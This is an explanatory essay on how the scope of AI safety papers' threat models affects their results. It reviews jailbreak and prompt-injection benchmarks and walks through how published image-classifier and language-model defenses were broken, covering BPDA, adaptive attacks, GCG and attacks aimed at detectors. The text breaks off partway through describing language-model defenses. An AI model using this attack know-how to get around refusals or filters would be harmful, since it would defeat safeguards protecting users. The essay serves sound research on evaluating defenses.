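# How the Scope of Peer-Reviewed AI Safety Papers Shapes the Threat Models the Field Studies

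## Threat models, scope and public peer reviews

Much of AI safety research involves building safeguards for AI systems and testing whether they work. A safeguard might be training that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, or a procedure that removes hazardous knowledge from a model. No test can include every possible attacker, so researchers choose which attackers to test against and in what settings. A paper's scope is the set of attackers and settings that its claims and tests cover. Before the paper appears at a conference, other researchers review it and can accept its scope, question it or ask for a wider one.

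The choice of threat model affects how well a safeguard appears to work. Refusal is a good example, since nearly every commercial chatbot relies on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models with 264 harmful requests. The models gave unsafe replies 11.08% of the time when the requests were in plain words, as someone with no knowledge of jailbreaks might write them, and 18.65% of the time when the same requests were reworded using eleven known techniques for getting around refusals.

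Individual models varied widely around these averages. The three smaller models lost about 21 percentage points of safety under attack, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies to the reworded requests than to the plain ones. Maple and colleagues don't treat that as proof of robustness, since the larger models may have refused because the wording looked like an attack, or failed to understand it, or the automated graders may have erred. The test also limited attackers to one message and did not let them alter the model, although anyone can download all eight models and change them.

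### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and the setting of the attack. Changing any of these can make a working safeguard fail.

Two attacker goals come up constantly in work on language models. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, so that the model acts against its user's intent. Prompt injection can also target peer review, and ICML, a large machine learning conference, forbids authors from planting text in a submission that would steer a reviewer's language model toward a favorable report.

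An attacker's knowledge and access tend to go together. White-box attackers can see a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal workings, while black-box attackers see only its outputs. Research on model stealing, in which an attacker queries a commercial model and trains a copy on the answers, shows that black-box attackers differ considerably in strength. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attackers by what they know of the target's training data and architecture, and by whether the model returns only a label, a set of probabilities, or an explanation along with its answer. It also considers a resource that earlier work had overlooked, a pre-trained model from which the attacker can start.

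Some attackers can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples to alter its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and fine-tune it without permission. Some companies also sell fine-tuning of models whose weights they keep private, so keeping the weights private does not by itself rule out this kind of attack.

The attacker's knowledge of the safeguard matters as much. A static attack is fixed in advance, whatever the defense, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test. Maple and colleagues used known techniques from papers, practitioners and community submissions and developed no new ones, so their benchmark is closer to static. They also keep the exact attack set secret, partly so that developers cannot train their models to pass it.

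The setting includes everything around the model that the attacker may or may not control. Examples are the system prompt (standing instructions the deployer places before the conversation), the randomness of the model's word choice, and whether the model can use tools.

Budget covers money, computing time and the number of tries, and it is easy to underrate because of how researchers report results. They usually report the attack success rate, which can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target requests on which the attack succeeds. These two rates can be very different. Suppose an attack on 100 harmful requests works on 20% of single tries. If 20 of the requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, ten tries at each still yield only 20 successful requests. If every request instead has a 20% chance of success on each try, its chance of at least one success in ten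 independent tries is $1-(1-0.2)^{10}$, or about 89%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. The average success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied. An attacker who can retry may benefit from prompts that work only some of the time, and the single-try average doesn't capture that benefit.

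The same paper formally defines a threat model for jailbreaks as a rule for what counts as success, a distribution over the harmful requests an attacker might make, and a set of conditions, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints. On this view, an attack success rate is an estimate, from a limited sample, of the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model. The estimate also depends on a judge, the person or program that decides whether each reply was a success. Judges make mistakes, and Maple and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. Readers therefore need to know both the threat model and the judge to interpret a success rate.

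### Three ways to narrow the scope

The most open way to narrow a paper's scope is to state which attackers or settings it excludes. Maple and colleagues list their exclusions near the start, so a reader who gets that far knows what the results cover. They leave out multi-turn conversations, images, models that use tools, extraction of the system prompt, poisoned training data, changes to the weights and any attack that needs access to a model's internal states.

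Conferences try to encourage this kind of candor. The NeurIPS handbook (2026), for example, tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. But a stated exclusion only helps if people see it. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, lets authors add appendices of any length and does not require reviewers to read them, so reviewers may miss an exclusion that appears only in an appendix.

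An unstated exclusion is an attacker or setting that a paper leaves out of its tests without saying so. A team might run every experiment with the same system prompt and never mention that another prompt could change the result. Readers then have to reconstruct the threat model from the experiments. Oliynyk and colleagues had to do this for most of the 47 papers they examined on stealing image classifiers, because only a minor fraction defined a threat model explicitly. Those papers propose attacks, so the figure doesn't apply directly to papers on safeguards, but it shows that a research area can grow to dozens of papers without explicit threat models becoming routine.

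A paper can also name an attacker but test only a weak version of it, with few attempts, a single setting or a limited budget, which is harder to spot. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some papers defined a threat model but ran no experiments that followed it. Weak tests can also be done in good faith. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defenses whose authors had already tried to attack them adaptively. Adaptive testing takes skill and effort, and authors who have spent months on a defense may not be the best people to break it.

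Security conferences have tried to address the problem through submission rules. USENIX, which runs one of the main ones, requires machine learning papers submitted to its 2027 symposium to include a threat model. It must describe the envisioned attackers, the parts of the system open to attack, and how general and practical the attack is. This should reduce unstated exclusions, but it does much less about weak tests, because a paper can describe a strong attacker and then test only a weak one.

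### What reviews and drafts make public

Finding out whether reviewers noticed a gap requires reading their reviews. At the machine learning conferences, several anonymous reviewers report on each paper and the authors reply. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the exchange and writes a meta-review. ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML all run this process on the website OpenReview, but they make different amounts of it public.

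ICLR has the most public review process. For its 2027 conference, it planned to release reviews on October 29, 2026, followed by two weeks in which anyone with an account could comment and authors could revise their papers. Software compares each revision with the original submission. Rejected papers become public along with their reviews, and papers withdrawn after the deadline stay online. Authors' names appear in every case, a practice that ICLR traces to the start of its experiment with open review.

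NeurIPS used to post reviews with its proceedings. The 2020 page for the paper by Tramer and colleagues still links to the reviews, the meta-review and the authors' feedback. Under the current rules, NeurIPS publishes reviews, meta-reviews and discussions with authors for accepted papers. For rejected papers, it publishes them only if the authors opt in within two weeks. ICML began to publish reviews in 2025 on a similar basis. In 2026 it added original submissions, so that readers can compare them with the final versions.

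These rules skew the evidence because, at NeurIPS and ICML, outsiders mostly see papers whose scope the reviewers tolerated. Cases in which a narrow threat model contributed to a paper's rejection are visible mainly at ICLR. A count of how often reviewers object to scope would probably be too low if it relied on NeurIPS and ICML.

Security conferences publish less of their peer reviews. Since 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has attached a meta-review of under 500 words to each accepted paper. The organizers wanted to stop reviewers from demanding extra work that was interesting but not crucial, while still giving their criticisms a place. For 2027, the symposium requires the meta-review to list the reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns. If authors address a concern in their final version, the person overseeing the revision deletes it, so the published list leaves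 out objections that led authors to run another test. The 2027 USENIX call treats submissions as confidential and makes no provision for publishing reviews, so the venue with the most explicit requirement for a threat model discloses little about how reviewers enforce it.

Language processing conferences often share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which collects review data that authors and reviewers agree to donate. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026), donated data on accepted papers may become public after acceptance, while data on other papers stays confidential for two years from submission.

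Successive drafts fill some of these gaps. Many authors post their papers on the preprint server arXiv, which keeps dated copies of each version. If the first version tests a safeguard against static attacks and the second, posted after the reviews, adds an adaptive one, comparing them shows what changed and roughly when. Early preprints are especially useful for NeurIPS papers. NeurIPS does not let authors revise during the response period, and its rules on public posting do not mention the submitted draft of an accepted paper, so an early preprint may be the only public copy of the text that reviewers criticized. Timing alone doesn't prove that a reviewer caused the change, because the authors may have already planned the experiment or added it in response to a rival paper. The evidence is strongest when a reviewer asks for a test, the authors promise it in their reply, and a later version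 contains it.

Public peer reviews leave out a good deal. Reviewers and area chairs hold a final discussion in private, which for ICLR 2027 ran from November 12 to December 2, and it can decide whether a paper is accepted. Readers also can't see the experiments that authors ran and left out, or the papers they never wrote because they expected reviewers to reject them. The public part of the record is not always reliable either. ICLR (2026) reports that during the discussion period for the 2026 conference, somebody exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. For papers from that year, a score that rose late in the discussion is therefore weak evidence that the authors had answered the reviewer's objection.

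### When an exclusion matters

Every paper leaves something out, so an exclusion alone is not grounds for criticism. An exclusion matters if lifting it changes the result, a plausible attacker could use what the paper excluded, and readers would take the paper's claim to cover it.

Evidence on whether the result changed usually comes from a later paper that attacks the same safeguard under wider conditions. The later paper will often report a higher success rate, but that alone doesn't show that the wider conditions changed the result. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if each is a valid measurement of its own quantity and it makes sense to compare the two quantities. If the later team used a more lenient judge, or counted the best of 50 tries where the original team counted one, part of the rise comes from the change in how success was measured. The limit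 on tries may itself be the exclusion being tested, in which case the comparison has to hold everything else fixed.

How plausible a threat is depends on the access and resources it requires. Fine-tuning is a realistic threat to a model that anyone can download, but a remote one to a model that a company keeps on its own servers and does not let customers train. How readers would have understood a paper's claims is the most open to dispute. The title, abstract and conclusion are the best guide, since many people read little else. An abstract that describes a model as "robust to jailbreaks" is likely to be read more broadly than one that describes it as resistant to a named list of attacks.

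The MLCommons benchmark shows that some of these conditions can hold without the others. Maple and colleagues exclude changes to model weights, yet all eight of their models are open-weight, so an attacker who changes the weights is plausible. However, they state their scope explicitly, and few readers would take a benchmark of single-message jailbreaks as evidence about fine-tuning. Their experiments also do not measure how much the results would change if attackers could retrain the models. On this evidence, the exclusion leaves a question for other researchers to test but is not a fault in the paper.

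A later attack refutes a paper's claim about a safeguard if it falls within the scope the authors claimed, even if their own tests of that attacker were too weak to reveal the problem. If the attack goes beyond a limit they stated plainly, the claim survives, though the safeguard may be of little use to anyone who faces the stronger attacker. Unstated exclusions are the hardest to judge, because the authors can say afterwards that they never meant to cover the attack, and critics can reply that the paper didn't mention this exclusion. The reviews and early drafts are then often the only evidence of what the authors had in mind before the safeguard failed.

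## Image-classifier defenses and what their reviewers asked

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign", to a picture. Researchers have spent more than a decade proposing ways to protect classifiers from images built to fool them, and other researchers have broken dozens of these defenses. Most of these papers shared one threat model, so it is fairly easy to tell whether a later attack stayed within a defense's scope. The attacks described here did. In most cases, the defenders had named a strong attacker but tested their defenses against a weaker one, and the peer reviews show how much of this the reviewers noticed.

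### The bounded attack

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a leading classifier labeled correctly, changed the pixels slightly and got different labels, although people could usually see no difference. Researchers call an input that somebody designs to cause a mistake an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, trace the field's focus on small changes to that result, and they describe the rules that most papers on defenses came to share. The attacker receives an image $x$ from the test data, with correct label $y$, and adds a change $\delta$ to it. The attacker wants the most damaging change within a limit $\epsilon$:

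$$\delta_{adv}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its output moves away from the right answer. The max-norm $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. A common limit for small color photographs is $\epsilon = 8/255$. Computers usually store the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each number by at most 8. Some papers limit the total distance between the two images instead. The attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the altered image. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

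This research task was attractive because it produced a single number, which groups using the same images and the same $\epsilon$ could compare directly. It also required no knowledge of self-driving cars or spam filters. A forum essay, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks ?*, attributes part of the appeal to ease, since one short equation defines the whole problem. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues pointed to well over fifty recent papers that followed roughly these rules.

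Robust accuracy is hard to measure because finding the worst possible change to an image is computationally intractable in general, so researchers run an approximate search. If the search fails, the image counts as robust, even though a better search might have found a harmful change within the limit. Measured robust accuracy is therefore never lower than the true figure, and a weak search makes any defense look better. Gilmer and colleagues noted that three earlier papers had re-tested defenses and found 18 of them less robust than first reported. They called it disquieting that the field relied so heavily on one metric when later work so often overturned the reported values.

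### The attackers it left out

Gilmer and colleagues also raised a more basic objection, that no real attacker would need to use the bounded attack. They sorted attackers by what each could submit to the classifier and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
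| A given image or video with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-matching cameras while guards look on |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that must deliver its advertisement, or malware that must still run |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

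People who pirate a boxing match don't care whether viewers notice that the picture is cropped. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no starting image to stay close to. In many of the examples, a less visible change would help the attacker somewhat, but if an invisible change failed, the attacker could make a visible one.

Papers on defenses often cited a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. The max-norm is also a poor measure of what people see. Viewers barely notice when a picture shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures this is a large change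 by any of the usual distance measures, so the standard rules exclude it.

This criticism is strong against successful defenses, since a classifier that resists eight-step pixel changes may still fail against a cropped video or a costume. It is weaker when a defense fails, because an attacker who may alter an image freely can also alter it slightly. A defense that fails against tiny changes therefore offers no dependable protection against the freer attacker either. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying the bounded problem. They object to papers that give security as the reason and then do not describe an attacker.

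The criticism had little visible effect on the six reviews that NeurIPS published of the two 2019 defenses covered here. The reviewers asked for stronger attacks within the pixel limit, and none asked how the defense would fare against an attacker who ignored that limit.

### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

Those requests followed criticism that had become well known the year before. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted to ICLR 2018 that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. They excluded two defenses with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

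The usual white-box attack follows the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A defense with obfuscated gradients makes this information unreliable. That stops the usual attack from finding images that fool the classifier, but such images still exist within the limit on pixel changes.

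A defense can deny an attacker a useful gradient in several ways. Some defenses include a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values, like the marks on a thermometer. A very small change in brightness usually flips none of them, so the gradient doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Other defenses alter the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Still others pass the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

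Athalye and colleagues found a way around each. Where a step had no slope, they ran the defense unchanged to get its output but used a smooth approximation of the step to calculate the gradient. They named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Where the defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. For the longest computations, they rewrote the problem using different variables. Thermometer encoding fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, at a limit of about 8/255. Two of the seven defenses kept 5% and 9%. The one they only partly broke kept 55% on MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

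The team kept to the limit and the access that each paper had specified, so its successful attacks counted against the papers' own claims. The papers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the defense, but their experiments left out attackers who used that knowledge well. This was the exclusion that mattered here, and the papers did not state it.

The same paper gave reviewers a way to catch such cases without running code, by checking whether a stronger attacker ever does worse than a weaker one. White-box attackers can do everything black-box attackers can, so if a paper reports that the black-box attack works better, its white-box attack has probably got stuck. The same is true if a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, if random guessing finds harmful images that the gradient search missed, or if a larger pixel limit brings no more successes. With no pixel limit, every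 attack should succeed every time. Gilmer and colleagues called such results "hardness inversion" and had found them in a number of papers.

### A detector that attackers were supposed to know about

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (NeurIPS 2019), Yu, Hu and colleagues tried to detect attacked images so that the system could refuse them, instead of trying to label them correctly. They began by noting that almost all earlier detectors had failed once attackers knew how they worked, and they promised unprecedented accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of their detector.

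The detector applies two tests, which rest on two facts about ordinary photographs. Random noise hardly ever changes a photograph's label, yet a deliberate search can find a nearby image with a different label quickly. The first test adds random noise $\eta$ to the image $x$ and measures how much the classifier's list of probabilities $h$ changes:

$$\Delta=\lVert h(x)-h(x+\eta)\rVert_1$$

The detector rejects the image if $\Delta$ is too large. The second test runs an attack on the image and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label. The detector also rejects the image if this takes too many steps.

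Together the tests are meant to make it hard for an attacker to pass both. An image only just inside the wrong category is easily disturbed by noise and fails the first test. An image deep inside the wrong category withstands noise, but changing its label back takes too many steps, so it fails the second. Yu and colleagues attacked their own detector with both tests in mind, and reported that in the worst case it caught 49% of attacks on ImageNet, a large and difficult collection of photographs, while wrongly rejecting 20% of ordinary images. Earlier detectors had caught none at the same rate of false alarms. Rejecting images at random at that rate would catch 20% of attacks, so the result was less impressive in absolute terms, but it would have been a real advance.

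Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) questioned the attack behind that figure. Reviewer 1 liked the paper but asked for more attacks aimed at the detector, including the boundary attack, which the reviewer thought would be easy to adapt. That attack needs only the classifier's final decisions. It starts from an image that is already misclassified but visibly different from the original, then moves it toward the original while keeping the wrong label. Reviewer 1 also objected to how the paper used BPDA. The reviewer thought the approximated terms had perfectly good gradients, which should have been calculated instead.

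Reviewer 2 asked what would stop an attacker from treating the detector as a black box and generating altered images until one passed. The reviewer also asked whether the second test would work for every kind of classifier and how long the method took to run. Reviewer 3 doubted the reasoning behind the second test and complained about the grammar.

None of the three reviewers noted in the published reviews whether the authors' response settled these points. The NeurIPS meta-review (2019) consists of a one-line summary of the method and two sentences of assessment. The area chair called the work "a good paper", described its comparison with earlier detectors as reasonably extensive, and asked only for some discussion of one related method, without mentioning stronger attacks.

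The following year, Tramer and colleagues attacked the defense under the threat model that Yu and colleagues had set. They reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacked images on either dataset.

Tramer and colleagues' explanation of the original 49% has two parts. Yu and colleagues' attack minimized a single formula, with one term for fooling the classifier, one for surviving random noise and two for getting past the second test. Tramer and colleagues suspected that the first term had outweighed the others, so that the attack did little to evade the detector. They also found that the code departed from the standard attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient and so takes steps of a fixed size. Yu and colleagues had used the gradient itself, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident,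 and the attack then barely moves. Yu and colleagues told them that this was intentional. The detector's second test counted steps in the same way, and Tramer and colleagues thought the defense would probably have worked better with the standard version.

The attack that succeeded was simpler than the one it replaced. Tramer and colleagues used the standard method to make an image that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the line between that image and the original for a point that both tests accepted, using the tests' results to decide which way to move. This is close to the attack Reviewer 2 had described, in which the attacker keeps trying until an image passes. Like Reviewer 1's boundary attack, it starts from a misclassified image and works back. Its success does not prove that the boundary attack would have worked, because the team did not report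 trying that attack on this detector and the first stage of their own attack relied on gradients. But both reviewers had identified the right weakness without access to the team's later analysis, and the paper was still published in the proceedings with its claim unchanged.

Reviewer 1 mistakenly thought the approximated terms had usable gradients, whereas Tramer and colleagues describe them as non-differentiable. Both still saw the use of BPDA as a weak point, and Tramer and colleagues concluded that BPDA is not a general solution for formulas that are hard to optimize.

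### Feature scattering and the promise of open code

Reviewers of feature scattering, a second defense at the same conference, were much more suspicious. Feature scattering is a form of adversarial training that creates the altered training images by disturbing the classifier's internal representation of a whole batch at once, while the standard method works on each image and its label separately. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the authors reported 68.6% robust accuracy against a standard 100-step gradient attack and 60.6% against a variant with a different loss. Reviewer 1 described this benchmark as by far the most competitive, and Reviewer 3 put the improvement over the best earlier method at four percentage points.

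*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) tested its defense against a black-box attack, in which the attacker prepares images against an undefended classifier and then uses them on the defended one. The attack reduced accuracy to 59.7%, slightly lower than under the strongest white-box attack, and all three NeurIPS reviewers found this odd. Such black-box attacks are very weak against most robust classifiers, and Reviewer 1 cited an accuracy of 86% for standard adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues had listed a black-box attack outperforming white-box attacks as a warning sign, and Reviewer 1 wrote that the evaluation "seems suspect".

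Reviewer 1 was also uneasy about the eight-point gap between the two white-box attacks, which normally give similar results after 100 steps. The detector paper, at the same conference, had a larger gap of the same kind. At one pixel limit, one version of the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other more than 32%, and this gap led Tramer and colleagues to look at the code. Reviewer 1 of that paper had noted generally that robustness varied greatly from attack to attack, but no reviewer there singled out the gap. Whether anyone followed up on such a gap depended on who happened to review the paper.

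The feature scattering rebuttal explained that the black-box table mistakenly contained figures from a white-box test. It also supplied stronger attacks and plots of how the attacks converged. Reviewer 1 raised the paper's score from 5 to 7 but remarked that the authors should have caught the mistake before submitting. Reviewer 2, who had asked for an attack that did not use gradients, moved from leaning toward rejection to acceptance but still considered the attack the authors chose weak.

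Reviewer 3 also found a problem with how the authors counted repeated attacks. They ran the attack five times from different starting points and reported the lowest accuracy from any single run. But an attacker needs only one of the five runs to work on a given image. Suppose each run fools the classifier on 40 of 100 images, but not always the same 40. The worst run gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If 50 different images were misclassified in at least one run, the correct figure is 50%. Reviewer 3 called this correction really important and asked for it in the final version.

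These reviewers did their job well, but the paper was accepted with some of their requests unmet, in large part because the authors had promised to release their code. Reviewer 1 said this promise contributed significantly to the higher score because others could easily check the claims, and Reviewer 3 made support for the paper conditional on it. The corrected table removed one reason to doubt the 60.6% figure, but a better attack might still lower it. The reviewers left that for anyone who later downloaded the model to test.

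### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive attacks

According to Tramer and colleagues, the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They wanted to know whether this better testing had produced better defenses. They picked 13 defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted, each meant to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all 13.

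All 13 defenses turned out to be weaker than their authors had claimed, and most did nothing to improve robustness. As in 2018, the re-test stayed within each paper's own threat model. Athalye and colleagues had needed to invent new techniques for the earlier re-test, but this time existing ones were enough. The team contacted each defense's authors before publishing, and those of 12 defenses replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

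The reasons for failure varied, but some recurred. Many authors had reused an attack designed to be adaptive against an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. Others had built attacks so complicated that nobody could tell why they failed. In several cases the attack was optimized for the wrong objective, so even a perfect search would have failed.

That last mistake can be subtle, as it was in a defense that used a separate detector for each category of image and accepted a label only if the detector for that category agreed. Tramer and colleagues thought its authors had done everything right and at first expected the defense to hold. The authors had tested it with an attack that first made the classifier give a wrong label and then altered the image to satisfy the detectors for all the wrong categories. Only the detector for the label the classifier had just given mattered, so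 the attack wasted its small allowance of pixel changes on the rest. With that corrected, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another, when the system was set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The authors had not hidden anything or skipped a test that the standard advice called for, and a reviewer would have had to work through the formula for the attack to see the flaw.

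Another defense, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels from an image and reconstructs it before classifying. The ME-Net paper reports about 50% accuracy under attack when the defense is combined with adversarial training. Tramer and colleagues reduced this to 32% by averaging the attack over 40 random deletions. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% on the same type of classifier, so adding ME-Net made the classifier less robust. This is probably because the classifier was trained against the paper's own weak attack and learned to resist little else.

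Tramer and colleagues concluded that no fixed set of attacks can settle whether a new defense works, because for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Researchers who re-tested twelve language-model defenses in 2025 ran into much the same difficulty.

### How reviewers valued the re-test

Tramer and colleagues submitted their re-test to NeurIPS, the kind of conference whose papers it criticizes. The three reviewers agreed that the experiments were sound but disagreed about whether the paper contributed enough.

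Reviewer 3 had the most doubts. Earlier papers had already shown that defenses tend to fail against stronger attacks, and this paper broke 13 defenses with publicly available techniques, so the technical part was not new. The reviewer suggested cutting some of the defenses and analyzing a few interesting ones in full. That would have made the paper easier to read, since most of the detail was in the supplement. It would also have weakened the main finding, which depended on the number of defenses and on the authors not having chosen them by result.

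The authors replied that the lack of new techniques was a strength. If they had invented new attacks, readers might have concluded that the defenders lacked the tools to test their own work properly, when in fact the defenders had the tools but had not used them well. This seems right. Showing that 13 teams could have broken their own defenses with published methods is better evidence about the state of the field than a clever new attack on one defense would have been.

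Reviewers 1 and 3 both asked whether software could carry out the attacks. AutoAttack, a package that runs a fixed set of attacks on a classifier without tuning, had just appeared. Tramer and colleagues report that it covered four of the 13 defenses they studied, and that it only partly broke two that they had broken completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the others, such as detectors. After Tramer and colleagues replied, Reviewer 1 wrote in an update that the comparison was now much clearer.

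Reviewer 2, who wrote as a security expert, thought the paper important because it showed how low the quality of accepted defense papers was, but complained that the authors had not described their attackers precisely enough. The reviewer found "white-box" and "black-box" too vague and wanted the authors to state, for each defense, whether the attacker could obtain gradients, probabilities, labels or training data. The authors apologized and explained that all 13 defenses assumed an attacker with full access, and that they had kept every original pixel limit. This fair request was the only one in the three NeurIPS review records discussed here that concerned how authors define an attacker, and it was made about the paper that attacked defenses rather than either of the two 2019 papers that proposed them.

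NeurIPS accepted the paper by Tramer and colleagues after several rounds of discussion. The area chair wrote in the meta-review that the first reviews had been mixed, and that reviewers now tended to agree the paper had value "although being not perfect". The meta-review for the detector that this paper broke had been more positive and much shorter. One comparison can't establish a general bias, and the two papers had different reviewers. Still, a researcher choosing a project for the year would have noticed that re-testing 13 defenses drew doubts about novelty, and that Reviewer 1 of the detector paper also marked it down slightly on novelty but didn't hold it back.

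### A defense at a security conference

Reviewers at a security conference also accepted a broken defense, even though such conferences have a longer tradition of thinking about attackers. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) discusses the defense without naming it. Carlini, who co-authored both re-tests described above, says he has broken more than 30 published defenses. The paper on this one contained results that could not be true.

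The paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Such an attacker can turn every image into the same plain gray square, because no pixel is ever more than 0.5 away from middle gray. The classifier must then guess or give every image the same label, so with ten digits, no defense can be right more than about 10% of the time. Carlini and others had already published this same observation twice.

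The authors also reported that the defense was 94% accurate under attack but only 83% accurate without one. According to Carlini, they explained that the defense improves accuracy by removing noise from the images. He replied that an attacker who left the images alone would then do more damage than the attack they had used. Athalye and colleagues had recommended the same check six years earlier, and it requires only the numbers in the paper. The evaluation of a defense accepted at the previous year's conference was even stranger, with results reported for pixel changes of up to 2.5 on the same 0-to-1 scale.

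Carlini then looked at the code. The authors had tested the defense by using BPDA on a step that did not need it, so their attack followed an approximate gradient when it could have used the real one. He removed the approximation by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%.

This description of the exchange that followed relies on Carlini's account. When he reported the error, the authors told him that their released code was incomplete and sent a new version with an additional component. This version contained the opposite mistake. The new component rounded numbers off, which leaves no useful gradient, so the test needed an approximation that it lacked. Carlini broke the defense again by changing one line, and the authors said another fix was coming. He wrote to them six times in six weeks, approached the conference's program chairs, and published his account in early May 2024, two weeks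 before the conference. The fix arrived at the end of the month with about 300 lines of changes, and he disabled it by removing one line.

The authors said they had left the extra components out of the paper because space was limited and the components were not fundamental to the method. Carlini replied that the defense failed without them, so either they were essential and belonged in the paper, or they were not and the published defense was insecure. By his account, the reviewers had never seen a description of the system the authors were by then defending.

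## Jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses tested on fixed attacks

Researchers who broke image defenses usually started with gradient attacks, which are automatic, take little compute, and find adversarial images far more reliably than a person could by hand. Language models had no comparably good attack when researchers began building defenses for them, so most papers used weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

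### Why tests changed with language

An attacker can't adjust a word gradually, as they can a pixel's brightness. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can use a gradient to find how to shift those numbers, but the shifted numbers rarely match a real token. The attacker then has to use a nearby token instead, which may undo the gain. Small changes in wording can also alter a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways.

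The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a short string of tokens to add to a harmful request. Nasr and colleagues point out that producing a 20-token string takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each). Other automated attacks use one language model to write prompts against another. Nasr and colleagues say that existing attacks are slow, expensive and hard to tune, and that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

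Papers on language-model defenses relied on two shortcuts. Some reused a published list of attack prompts that had worked on earlier models, which is clearly a static attack. Others ran a general-purpose algorithm such as GCG with little compute. These tests are harder to classify, because the algorithm adjusts its prompts to the defended model but has not itself been adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues consider these practices "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

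Fixed lists take few resources to run, and every team can use the same prompts and compare results, much as image researchers could compare results at the same pixel limit. But defenders can see the lists. Developers had trained several of the re-tested defenses on known attacks, so testing those defenses on similar attacks mainly shows that the training worked.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

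Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that work in different ways, three of which change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on it. RPO uses an optimization algorithm to find wording that stops a model from answering harmful requests.

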